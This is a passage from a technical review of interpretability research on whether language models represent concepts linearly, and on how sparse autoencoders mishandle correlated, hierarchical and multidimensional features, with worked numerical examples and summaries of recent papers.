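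Two vectors that have the same inner product with every x are identical within the space the x's span. The difference between "queen" and "king" is therefore parallel to the difference between "woman" and "man". This argument compares two values at a time, so the restriction to binary concepts is mostly for convenience.

The independence assumption matters more. If half of all royals were female but only 30% of commoners, the log-odds would be zero in contexts about royalty and −0.85 in contexts about commoners, and the proof would no longer give a single direction. Jiang and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case. A concept's neighbours are the concepts it still depends on once all the others are known. With k neighbours, its difference vectors lie in a subspace of at most 2ᵏ dimensions, ignoring the part of the space that the proof leaves aside. The limit is one dimension with no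 neighbours, two with one neighbour and 32 with five. Because this is only an upper limit, a model can represent dependent concepts without using the extra dimensions.

The second route uses contexts that determine the concept, such as "She is the", and doesn't need independence. The probability of "king" after this context should be zero, but the exponential of a finite number is never zero, so training keeps pushing x·(u("queen") − u("king")) upwards. It does the same for "woman" and "man". In contexts that call for a male word, it pushes both products downwards.

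Learning each difference vector thus involves the same two-class problem of separating "female" contexts from "male" ones. By a known theorem, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, converges on the direction that separates two such classes by the widest margin. All the difference vectors therefore approach the same direction, regardless of how gender is linked to other concepts. The proof needs the binary assumption because it relies on a theorem about two classes.

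The proof covers only a small part of real training. It uses a simplified loss with two contexts per concept, one for each value, and keeps the contexts' activation vectors fixed. A second version trains everything together, but the vectors must start out perpendicular and equally long. The model of language also builds in causal separability by assuming that every combination of concepts has a token, even "dog" without "mammal".

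Simulations suggest the result holds more widely. Jiang and colleagues generated data from three to seven concepts with random dependencies. Difference vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means parallel. Linear directions also appeared when some combinations were missing. But the dependencies were mild, because the researchers drew every conditional probability from between 0.3 and 0.7. In real text, words such as "Christmas" and "December" are much more strongly linked.

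The theory also predicts that concepts will be orthogonal if no chain of dependencies connects them. In the simulations, given enough dimensions, nearly all concepts ended up almost orthogonal, even when they depended on one another.

In LLaMA-2, directions from translated sentences aligned more closely with matching word directions than with unrelated ones, but the matching directions aligned much less closely than in the simulations. One reason the researchers suggest is that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension.

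### Categories and hierarchies

Word pairs can't define "animal", because no word is the non-animal counterpart of "dog". "Animal" and "mammal" also aren't causally separable. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) handles such concepts by defining an attribute as a set of words. "Mammal" is subordinate to "animal" if every mammal word is also an animal word.

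They then add a condition for steering. Pushing a model towards "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird, or of a dog against a cat. This holds exactly only if every animal word has the same inner product with the animal direction. If "dog" had a larger one than "cat", the push would also favour dogs over cats. With a suitable choice of origin, every non-animal word has an inner product of zero with that direction.

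This is a strong form of the binary assumption because it requires a penguin to be exactly as much a bird as a robin is. The researchers expect a trained model to meet the condition only approximately, with little variation within a category.

In return, each attribute gets a vector with a definite length, equal to the inner product that its words share. This makes it possible to add and subtract attributes, and several results follow:

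- The animal vector is orthogonal to the difference between the mammal and animal vectors. "Mammal" is therefore "animal" plus a perpendicular part that distinguishes mammals from other animals.
- The animal vector is orthogonal to the difference between "bird" and "mammal", because a push towards "animal" must not favour either.
- The vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" are the corners of a triangle. A category with k values forms a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle in k − 1 dimensions, provided that the model can give those values any set of probabilities.

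The vectors for "animal" and "mammal" are not orthogonal, since the mammal vector contains the whole animal vector. The category "kind of animal" takes up several dimensions, but the theory builds it from binary attributes with one direction each. Any list of attributes, even an unrelated one like "dog", "sandwich" and "running", forms a polytope (a shape with flat sides), so finding a polytope is not evidence that a category is natural.

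Park and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. They took attributes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and kept the 593 noun attributes and 364 verb attributes that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each attribute, they estimated a vector from 80% of its words and measured how far the remaining 20% extended along it. For most noun attributes, the held-out words extended clearly further than random words did. Park and colleagues also found the predicted right angles.

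Lee, Canby and colleagues report a serious objection to the evidence from orthogonality. When the original comparison replaced the parent category with a random vector r, orthogonality disappeared. But (mammal − r)·r equals mammal·r − ‖r‖², and mammal·r is close to zero in a high-dimensional space. The dot product is therefore approximately −‖r‖², which can't be zero whatever the model has learned.

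Right angles can also appear without any hierarchy of meaning. Suppose a vocabulary has four animal words with perpendicular vectors that carry no information about meaning, and we use the average of a category's words as its vector:

| Item | Vector |
| --- | --- |
| "dog" | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| "cat" | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| "eagle" | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| "trout" | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| animal: average of all four | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
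| mammal: average of "dog" and "cat" | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| mammal − animal | (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25) |

The inner product of the last vector with the animal vector is zero, as the theory predicts. But a "category" of "dog" and "trout" would give the same result, because the right angle appears only because one list of words contains the other. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space behave similarly, since they are nearly perpendicular.

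The held-out words provide better evidence, because if word vectors were random, a new animal word would extend no further along the animal vector than any other word. The WordNet study therefore supports the claim that many categories have a shared direction, but offers much less support for the claim that right angles encode the hierarchy.

### Concepts with any number of values

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the binary assumption. In their model of language, a concept can have any finite number of values, and concepts can influence one another in any causal arrangement. They also drop the requirement that text reveals its concepts completely, so different combinations of concepts may produce the same sentence. Their main result is

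x ≈ A·(log p1, log p2, …, log pL) + b

Here p1 to pL are the probabilities of all combinations of concept values given the text so far, A is a fixed matrix, and b is a fixed vector. The approximation improves as the text and the next token together leave less doubt about the concepts. It also requires some technical conditions, including that there are enough tokens whose probabilities over concepts differ only slightly.

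If two contexts differ in only one concept, the difference between their activation vectors depends only on the log-probabilities of that concept's values. A two-valued concept therefore has a single direction, while a concept with more values may span several dimensions. The proof does not assume that concepts are independent.

In this theory, concepts are discrete but their representation is graded, because the activation vector reflects probabilities. Suppose a text is either French or English. If the model gives French a probability of 0.6, the log-odds are 0.4, and at 0.99 they are 4.6. The position along the French direction would therefore show how strong the evidence for French is. The probes in the word-pair theory also give graded values for discrete concepts.

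The list of combinations grows very quickly with the number of concepts. Twenty binary concepts already have more than a million combinations, while an activation vector has a few thousand entries. The matrix A must therefore compress the list heavily, and we can't tell from the formula alone how many concepts remain readable.

So far, the tests cover only binary concepts. Liu and colleagues simulated two-valued variables, and their experiments on language models reused the 27 binary concepts from the word-pair study. In LLaMA-2 and the Pythia family of open models, the probe for each concept lined up much better with that concept's own direction than with the directions of other concepts. This result agrees with the theory, but doesn't show what happens to concepts with more than two values.

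Liu and colleagues also used these concepts to evaluate SAEs, by correlating each probe's probability with the latent that matched it best. All four types of SAE had average correlations below 0.8. The best was a new version with an extra term that encourages latents to vary together. They added this term because, in their theory, concepts depend strongly on one another, and an ordinary sparsity penalty doesn't account for that.

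### Linear structure from the architecture

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that linear structure comes from the network's design. In a language model, attention heads move information between tokens through fixed matrices, and the last step before the output is also linear. Suppose one of these steps reads a feature from the activation vector x as r·x, where r is a fixed vector. Any two contexts with the same value of the feature must then give the same r·x, so their activation vectors can differ only at right angles to r. The information this step uses therefore lies in the same subspace in every context. For example, "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" would share a component, however different the surrounding sentences.

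The argument doesn't require features to be binary or independent. Saurez and colleagues show that a feature with K values needs at most K − 1 dimensions, so a binary feature needs exactly one. The limit for the seven days of the week is six, although arranging them in a circle uses only two. Saurez and colleagues don't explain when a model will use fewer dimensions than the limit.

The theorem assumes that a linear step can read the feature, which is much of what a supporter of the linear representation hypothesis would like to prove. It doesn't show that any particular concept meets this condition, and it doesn't cover features that work through nonlinear parts of the network, such as the calculation of which tokens an attention head attends to.

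One of their experiments supports the link with linear read-outs. They trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, but replaced its linear output step with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activation vectors reached only about 20%. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the probe succeeded. So linear structure can arise without a linear output step, but doesn't have to. The proofs by Jiang and colleagues assume a linear output step, so this result doesn't contradict them.

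Saurez and colleagues also tested whether a word's own activation vector can serve as the direction for its concept. In Llama 3 8B, they used the vectors for words such as "France" to classify descriptions that didn't contain the word. The best attention head picked the right country out of five for 83% of descriptions and the right kind of animal out of six for 84%, but the right emotion out of six for only 52%. These figures are somewhat higher than a typical head's would be, because they come from the best of many heads.

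### From the last layer to the middle ones

The proofs in Jiang and colleagues' paper and in both papers by Park and colleagues apply only to the last layer, where x is multiplied by the output vectors. But Lee, Canby and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear representations and the most effective steering in the middle layers. Several of the known nonlinear representations come from the last layer, where the theory should work best. Saurez and colleagues' argument also covers attention heads in earlier layers, but it can't explain why the middle layers do better.

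Independence may not favour linear structure. Lee, Canby and colleagues describe experiments in which Merullo and colleagues found that one linear map can capture a relation such as country and capital if the two names often occur together in the training data. They found no such map for rarer pairings, such as a company and its chief executive. Nobody has shown that frequent co-occurrence causes the linear structure, only that the two are correlated.

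The table shows how much each theory relies on the three assumptions. An assumption is "required" if the definition or proof depends on it, "convenient" if it simplifies work that could proceed without it, and "absent" if the theory doesn't make it.

| Theory | Concepts are binary | Concepts are statistically independent | Each concept has one dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Park and colleagues, word pairs | Convenient | Convenient: used to calculate the inner product | Required by the definition |
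| Jiang and colleagues, equal log-odds | Convenient | Required for a single direction | Absent: a result of the proof |
| Jiang and colleagues, gradient descent | Required | Absent | Absent: a result of the proof |
| Park and colleagues, hierarchies | Required for attributes | Convenient: used to calculate the inner product | Required for attributes, absent for categories |
| Liu and colleagues, discrete concepts | Absent | Absent | Absent |
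| Saurez and colleagues, linear read-outs | Absent | Absent | Absent: follows only for binary features |

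## Are features independent of one another?

Features in ordinary text depend on one another, and most of the theories in the last section allow for this. Sparse autoencoders handle it less well because their training objective scores each latent separately. When two features occur together, a dictionary that misrepresents them can score better than a correct one.

### The sparsity penalty as a prior

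The literature calls the SAE's sparsity penalty, λ·(z1 + … + zM), an L1 penalty, because the sum of non-negative activations is their L1 norm. It has a statistical interpretation. Suppose each activation is a random draw from an exponential distribution, which makes small values common and large ones rare. Its density is r·exp(−r·z), where r sets how quickly large values become rare. If the draws are independent, the density of the whole list is the product of the separate densities:

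p(z1, …, zM) = r·exp(−r·z1) · … · r·exp(−r·zM)

Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum:

−log p(z1, …, zM) = r·(z1 + … + zM) + constant

Suppose also that x equals the dictionary's reconstruction plus normally distributed noise with variance σ² in each entry. The negative logarithm of the noise density is then ‖x − x̂‖²/(2σ²) plus another constant. Adding the two expressions and multiplying by 2σ² gives the SAE's loss, with λ = 2σ²r. So for a fixed dictionary, the activations with the lowest loss are the most probable ones under this model.

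The prior is the distribution of the activations before x is observed. Here it is a product with one factor per latent, which is the definition of statistical independence.

In the earlier example, "ferry" and "harbour" each apply to one token in a hundred. If half of the ferry tokens are also harbour tokens, both features apply to one token in 200, and the negative natural logarithm of that probability is 5.3. If the features were independent, both would apply to one token in 10,000, and the negative logarithm would be 9.2. A penalty derived from a prior that included the link would therefore be much smaller for this pair than for two unrelated features. The L1 penalty is 2λ for any two latents at strength 1, however often they occur together.

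This preference doesn't force the latents to be independent. If x contains a feature at strength 1 along a direction perpendicular to the other features, leaving it out adds 1 to the squared error and reduces the penalty by only λ, which was 0.01 in the ferry example. So the encoder will activate both latents when both features are clearly present, and the latents of a trained SAE can be strongly correlated. The prior matters most when two dictionaries reconstruct the activation vectors about equally well, because the penalty then determines which one has the lower loss.

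Using the penalty also doesn't require assuming that features actually follow exponential distributions. A draw from an exponential distribution is practically never exactly zero, so if features did follow one, every latent would be active on every input. SAE activations contain zeros because training optimizes for the most probable activations, which are often zero, the lowest value allowed.

### What changes under a top-k rule

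The top-k rule does not penalize the strength of an activation. In statistical terms, every set of at most k latents is equally acceptable and every larger set is impossible. The latents are not quite independent under this rule, because each active latent takes up one of the k places. If we picked two of the six latents in the ferry example at random, each latent would have a 1 in 3 chance of being picked and each pair a 1 in 15 chance. If the latents were independent, each pair would have a 1 in 9 chance. With k in the hundreds, this difference is negligible, and the rule's main effect is to limit the number of active latents, so an input with more than k features will lose some of them, however they are related.

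Two newer types of SAE relax the limit on active latents. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, sets any activation below it to zero, and is trained with a penalty on the approximate number of active latents. This penalty is still a sum over individual latents, and it is not reduced for pairs that belong together.

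### When one feature implies another

Hierarchies are the most extreme form of dependence. Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors representing "animal" and "dog". Every dog is an animal, so the activation vector is p + c for a dog and p for any other animal in this small example. The table compares the correct dictionary with one that replaces c with a combined direction, (p + c)/√2.

| Input | Activation vector | Activations with p and c | Sum | Activations with p and (p + c)/√2 | Sum |
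| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | p | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Dog | p + c | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. On dogs, the second uses one latent where the first uses two, so it has a lower L1 penalty. But its "animal" latent doesn't activate on dogs.

An ordinary encoder can produce this pattern. For the animal latent, the encoder vector p − c gives 1 on a cat and 0 on a dog. For the combined latent, the encoder vector √2·c gives 0 on a cat and 1.41 on a dog.

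The change adds no reconstruction error only because "dog" never occurs without "animal". If c could appear alone, as "harbour" can without "ferry", reconstructing it with the second dictionary would require a negative amount of p, which the ReLU rules out. The best reconstruction would then be 0.71 of the combined direction, which leaves a squared error of 0.5.

Both dictionaries in this example satisfy a top-k rule with k = 2, so the rule doesn't favor either one. In a real SAE, though, the second dictionary uses one fewer latent on every dog input, so another latent can be active and reduce the error. Top-k therefore creates a similar pressure toward the second dictionary.

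A latent that seems to mark words beginning with S may not activate on "short", because a latent for that particular word already includes the S direction. Interpretability researchers call this effect feature absorption. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied it in *A is for Absorption* (2024) using the first letters of words, because anyone can check the right answer for every token. A researcher who looks only at texts that activate the S latent will see nothing wrong, since all of them contain words beginning with S. To find the exceptions, the researcher has to search for S words that don't activate the latent.

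### Too few active latents

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty while leaving the reconstruction intact. Another distortion lowers the reconstruction error, and it requires only that features be correlated, not that one implies the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that this distortion appears when an SAE's L0 is too low.

Their smallest experiment used five perpendicular features in a space of 20 dimensions. Each feature was active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. The researchers then started a second SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because it averages over a batch. The latents for the other four features each picked up a positive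 component of the first feature. When the correlation was −0.4, they picked up a negative component instead, and when it was zero, they didn't pick up any. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

A case with two features shows why training does this. Suppose "ferry" occurs alone on 20% of inputs, "harbour" alone on another 20%, and both on 40%. Their directions are perpendicular, each has strength 1 when present, and the SAE may use only one latent per input. These are the squared errors:

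| Dictionary | Ferry alone | Harbour alone | Both | Average over all inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Ferry" and "harbour" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| "Ferry plus harbour" and "harbour" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The correct dictionary has to drop one feature whenever both are present, while the mixed dictionary is wrong only when a ferry appears alone, which is less common. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that in a model of this kind the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it even when it starts there. The proof requires only that the two features sometimes occur together, as independent features also do, so a severe shortage of active latents can mix features that are uncorrelated. In the five-feature model the shortage was mild, and correlation determined which features mixed.

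The researchers saw the same pattern with 50 features, random correlations and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0. With an L0 of 18, some latents were wrong but many were still correct. An SAE whose L0 started too high and was lowered to 11 during training learned the correct features, but one whose L0 started at 2 and was raised to 11 kept many wrong ones.

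This undermines the common practice of comparing SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the method with the lower curve. At any L0 below the true value, researchers who did this would choose a dictionary that mixes features over a perfect one.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the overlap between latents as an indirect sign of it. Mixed latents share components, which makes their directions overlap. In the 50-feature model, the average overlap between pairs of latents was lowest at the true L0. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both models, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which tests how well a handful of latents can predict a labelled property, also worked best at an L0 near 200, across more than 100 tasks. Many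 publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, so the researchers conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

The overlap measure assumes that the network's features are nearly perpendicular. Prieto and colleagues found that a network can benefit from giving related features overlapping directions, in which case the dictionary with the least overlap would not be the right one. The probing results don't depend on this assumption, so they are stronger evidence. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low, because one of the Gemma curves is almost flat over a wide range.

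There may also be no single correct L0 for a whole dictionary. In another layer of Gemma, at an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed, judging by their responses to ordinary text. If each latent needs its own threshold, that would help explain why JumpReLU did better than BatchTopK at high L0.

Mixing affects steering. "French poetry" and "Harry Potter" rarely occur together, so in an SAE with too low an L0, the latent for French poetry may contain a negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature. Adding this latent to an activation vector would then also subtract "Harry Potter", which could produce a vector that never occurs when the model processes real text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this explains some of the disappointing results of steering with SAEs, but they didn't test this.

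Raising L0 doesn't fix the problem if the dictionary has too few latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso had already described mixing in SAEs that are too narrow, and called it feature hedging. In *Sparse but Wrong*, an SAE with 25 latents for the 50 features did best at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most frequent features. Even at that L0, its latents contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own. A language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents, so some hedging is likely in every dictionary.

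### A benchmark with known features

It's hard to tell from only five or 50 features how much these distortions matter at a realistic scale. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore uses artificial activation vectors generated from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The vectors are sums of feature directions by construction, so nonlinear features can't be the reason an SAE fails on them.

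To correlate the features, the generator draws a normally distributed number for each one, with chosen correlations between the numbers. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold, which is higher for rarer features. The generator then imposes a hierarchy on 10,880 of the features, arranged in 128 trees. A child feature can fire only if its parent does, and at most one child of each parent can fire at a time, as with "dog" and "bird" under "animal". The child's strength also rises and falls with the parent's. About 34 features are active on an average input.

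The researchers trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, at values of L0 from 15 to 45. They matched every latent with the feature whose direction was closest, and measured how well the latent's firing detected that feature using an F1 score, which is 1 if the latent fires on every occurrence of the feature and nowhere else. The best type of SAE averaged about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features.

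The gap between the probes and the SAEs shows that the information could be read linearly and that the SAEs didn't fully recover it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the probes were trained with labels and the SAEs learned the features without them. It also combines several difficulties, since the features are correlated, hierarchical and in superposition, and there are four times as many features as latents.

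In experiments that varied correlation separately, stronger random correlations generally improved the reconstructions but slightly lowered the F1 scores, which is what mixing would produce. The match between latent directions and feature directions showed no clear trend. These effects were smaller than the effect of squeezing the features into fewer dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the hierarchy, itself an extreme form of correlation, probably masked the effects of the weaker correlations. They acknowledge that nobody knows what levels of correlation and hierarchy would be realistic.

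### Which latents occur together in language models?

We can observe only latents in a language model, and their co-occurrence is indirect evidence about features. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b and recorded which of an SAE's roughly 16,000 latents fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They measured the link between two latents in several ways, including the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. The phi coefficient for "ferry" and "harbour" in the example above would be about 0.5. They then grouped latents that tended to fire together, without using the latents' directions.

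Dividing the latents into two groups separated those for computer code and mathematics from those for English prose. With three groups, the prose latents split roughly into those for short messages and dialogue and those for long scientific texts. The groups also occupied different regions of the activation space. A classifier could predict a latent's group from its direction, with accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. Comparing these groups with groups based only on direction gave a figure of 954 standard deviations. These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure the strength of the relationship, because a weak tendency across thousands of latents can be just as statistically significant.

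The clusters may exist because the network itself gives related features similar directions, as Prieto and colleagues' networks did. Alternatively, the SAE may have created some of the overlap. Its average L0 was only 41, far below the roughly 200 that *Sparse but Wrong* suggests for the same model, and an SAE with too low an L0 mixes correlated features into one another's latents. This explanation doesn't fit the clusters exactly, because the mixing depends on features that are active on the same token, while Li and colleagues counted co-occurrence over whole blocks. Repeating the analysis with a higher L0 would show how much of the clustering remains.

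*Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2024) also gives a theoretical reason to expect nested features in any network that learns from varied data. It models the data as randomly occupied points on a grid with many dimensions. Neighbouring points form clusters, and near the density at which one cluster begins to dominate, large clusters contain smaller clusters that resemble the whole. A network that maps such data would need features for clusters, for subclusters and so on. Features at several levels would be active on the same input, while features for separate clusters would exclude one another. The model fits the hierarchies that SAEs seem to find, but the agreement is so far only qualitative, and the random grid is a strong simplification.

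### Dependence from one token to the next

The SAE's loss for a text is the sum of its losses on the individual tokens, so the implied prior treats activations as independent across tokens as well as across latents. Suppose 1% of tokens are French and a French token is followed by another 99% of the time. The negative natural log of the probability that a token is French is then 4.6 for a random token but 0.01 after a French one. Yet for a given activation of the French latent, the L1 penalty is the same on the hundredth French token as on the first.

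*Priors in Time* (Lubana and colleagues, 2025) criticizes SAEs in general for a prior that treats every token as an independent draw. It argues that a language model's activation vectors change systematically in the course of a text. They span more dimensions as the context grows, and the correlations between concepts depend on what came before. The independence assumption does not allow for these changes.

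### Does adding a property leave the others in place?

If a network stores separable features independently, changing one should leave the others unchanged. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* with short sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents that fire on "shovel" in the first sentence should also fire in the second, perhaps along with others for the colour.

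They built 200 series of this kind, with up to five adjectives before a noun, and counted how many of the noun's original latents stopped firing. If "shovel" activated 50 latents in the short sentence and only 35 of these in the longer one, the loss would be 30%. The measured losses were typically between 20% and 60%, and they rose with the number of adjectives and often with the depth of the layer. But on artificial data with known features, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept the latents for each feature when another feature was added. SAEs with a strict top-k rule can't pass this test, because once all k places are in use, any newly active latent must displace another.

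Absorption, in which a latent for something like "garden tools in a certain colour" replaces a general one, could explain some of the loss. But SAEs designed to reduce absorption lost latents in much the same way. Bolik and colleagues also doubt that interference between overlapping directions is enough to explain the size of the loss.

In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. For about 80% of this group, the encoder results on the noun were close to zero rather than strongly negative. A latent that was barely active and then drops just below its threshold counts as lost in this test, even if the activation vector has changed little. The percentages of lost latents may therefore overstate how much the representation changed.

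Some changes may also be appropriate, because "shovel" directly follows "a" in the first sentence but not in the second, and a latent that tracks this should switch off. The experiment is good evidence against treating the active latents as a simple list of an object's properties. It is weaker evidence that the network's own features are inseparable, and it covers only adjectives before nouns.

### Do pairs of features add something of their own?

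Even if two features are statistically independent, their joint effect on the activation vector may differ from the sum of their separate effects. For example, "surprise" combined with "birthday" suggests joy, while "surprise" combined with "diagnosis" suggests fear. An SAE's decoder only adds latents together, so it can capture this difference only with a separate latent for the combination.

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) looked for missing terms in an SAE's reconstruction error. He trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the SAE's errors from its latents. This model had a linear part, in which each latent contributes in proportion to its activation, and an interaction part, in which pairs of latents contribute in proportion to the product of their activations. Together the two parts reduced the reconstruction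 error by 23.4%, with 95.5% of the correction coming from the linear part and 4.5% from the interaction part.

Most of what the SAE had missed was therefore linear. This may be partly because the comparison limited the SAE to its 250 strongest latents per token, which left a lot for a linear correction to restore. When Claflin trained all the components together, the error was 41.3% lower than a standard SAE's, but he notes that the gains from the interaction part again largely overlapped with those from the linear part.

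Claflin also tested whether an interaction affects the model's output. He decomposed the interaction part with a second SAE and chose, out of 7,500 latents, the one that responded most strongly to differences in the text's formality and emotion. Changing its activation shifted the model's preference for four groups of words, and the effect of formality depended on emotion (F = 5.06, p = 0.027). A control latent showed no such pattern. This evidence is weak because it comes from one selected latent in one 3-billion-parameter model. Claflin couldn't work out what the interaction latents represent, because the texts that activated them most strongly mainly contained words such as "that" and punctuation marks. His results suggest that interactions exist, but they don't show that adding features together is a poor approximation.

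### Repairs for hierarchy and time

The most successful fix so far changes the training objective so that general latents have to work without the specific ones. A Matryoshka SAE divides its dictionary into nested parts. *SynthSAEBench* used parts containing the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. Each part must reconstruct the activation vector by itself, and the training loss is the sum of the parts' losses.

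The dog example shows how this counteracts absorption. Suppose the smaller part contains only the animal latent, and the full dictionary contains both latents. If the animal latent fires on a dog, the smaller part has a squared error of 1, because it lacks the dog direction. If the animal latent doesn't fire, the error is 2. With an L1 penalty in both parts, the total loss on a dog is 1 + 3λ for the correct dictionary and 2 + 1.41λ for the one with absorption. The correct dictionary therefore has the lower loss when λ is below 0.63.

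The same pressure can cause hedging. Because the smaller part of the dictionary has no latent for "dog", tilting the animal direction slightly towards "dog" reduces its error. Nesting therefore reduces absorption but risks increasing hedging. Matryoshka SAEs did better on balance in *SynthSAEBench*, with an F1 score of 0.88 and the closest match to the true directions, although their reconstructions were comparatively poor. At low L0 they also had many latents that almost never fired. In Bolik and colleagues' experiments, the SAEs meant to reduce absorption were also Matryoshka SAEs, and nesting didn't keep the noun's latents active when adjectives were added.

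Matching pursuit changes the encoder instead. It selects latents one at a time, starting with the one whose direction best fits the activation vector. It then subtracts that latent's contribution and repeats the search on the remainder. With the correct dictionary, an input that is mostly "animal" with a little "dog" would first activate the animal latent and then the dog latent. Each choice can therefore depend on earlier ones, which a single pass through an ordinary encoder doesn't allow.

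In their benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that matching pursuit gave the best reconstructions but scored poorly on F1 and on the match with the true directions. When they packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved but its latents became less accurate. This is probably because more overlap between features gives the step-by-step search more ways to build a vector out of the wrong directions. A more flexible encoder doesn't help if the training objective still measures only reconstruction.

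The extra term that Liu and colleagues added to their SAE addresses correlation more directly. *Priors in Time* proposes handling dependence over time by splitting each activation vector into a part that can be predicted from earlier tokens and a remainder that carries new information. A topic that persists for a paragraph then falls mainly into the predictable part, so the method doesn't have to identify it again at every token. Lubana and colleagues report that this separated slowly changing from fast-changing information better than standard SAEs did. They also report that it gave a better account of garden-path sentences, such as "The old man the boat", where the reader must revise an early guess about the grammar.

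## Does each feature need only one dimension?

Language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is the standard counterexample to one-dimensional features. However, this circle may refute only part of the linear representation hypothesis.

### Linear does not mean one-dimensional

Suppose a network stores the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius one, with Monday at (1, 0) and each later day about 51 degrees further round. The circle lies in a flat plane, and the network can add a point in that plane to its other features as usual. Two linear probes recover the two coordinates. A single matrix, which rotates the plane by the same angle, turns each day into the next.

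A single direction can't both distinguish all seven days and preserve their calendar order. A read-out along Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for both Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for both Thursday and Friday. Tilting the direction ten degrees towards Tuesday gives each day a different value, so a probe could tell them apart, but from highest to lowest the days run Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday, which isn't calendar order.

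In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) accept that an activation vector is a sparse sum of representations and dispute only that every representation lies along a line. The distinction between these two claims came out of a debate over an earlier draft of the paper. Chris Olah contributed to that debate with a 2024 note on what "linear representation" and "multidimensional feature" mean.

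"Dimension" has two meanings here. One number, the angle, is enough to fix a position on a circle, but the circle needs two dimensions of activation space. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls the first count the intrinsic dimension and the second the embedding dimension. A helix has an intrinsic dimension of one and an embedding dimension of three. A dictionary's directions have to span the space that the shape occupies, so the embedding dimension is the one that matters for a dictionary.

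### When two dimensions make one feature

Any two features together occupy a plane, so we need a rule for telling one two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional ones. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts in one of these ways:

- The parts are statistically independent. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
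- The feature is a mixture, in which some of the data lies in fewer dimensions than the rest and the parts don't occur together. Their example is the breed of a dog, with a separate direction for each breed.

If no rotation and shift achieves either split, the feature is irreducible. A unit circle is irreducible. However we turn the axes, a horizontal coordinate of 0.6 means the vertical one is 0.8 or −0.8, so the coordinates are never independent. No large share of the circle lies on a straight line, either.

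Real data never satisfy such definitions exactly, so the researchers replaced them with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates (how much one reveals about the other) over 1,000 rotations of the axes. The mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits into a narrow band around a straight line, extending on each side by a tenth of the points' typical distance from the line. In artificial data, such a band held 64% of the points of a mixture but only 18% of those of an irreducible feature. A good candidate for a two-dimensional feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

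Using scores also avoids a problem with the literal definition, which makes any seven isolated points a mixture because a line can pass through two of them. The band around that line holds only two of the seven points, or 29%, so the weekdays still score as a plausible circle.

The definition is purely statistical, which Engels and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Latitude and longitude are independent for places spread evenly over a rectangle, but for towns in Croatia, which is shaped like a boomerang, no rotation would make them independent, so they would count as one irreducible feature. Whether a feature counts as irreducible can therefore depend on the texts used, even if the network stays the same. The researchers also considered a definition based on using interventions to test whether the parts can do a task separately. They didn't adopt it as their main definition because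 it requires choosing a task first, and they wanted to search for features without knowing what to look for.

### The weekday and month circles

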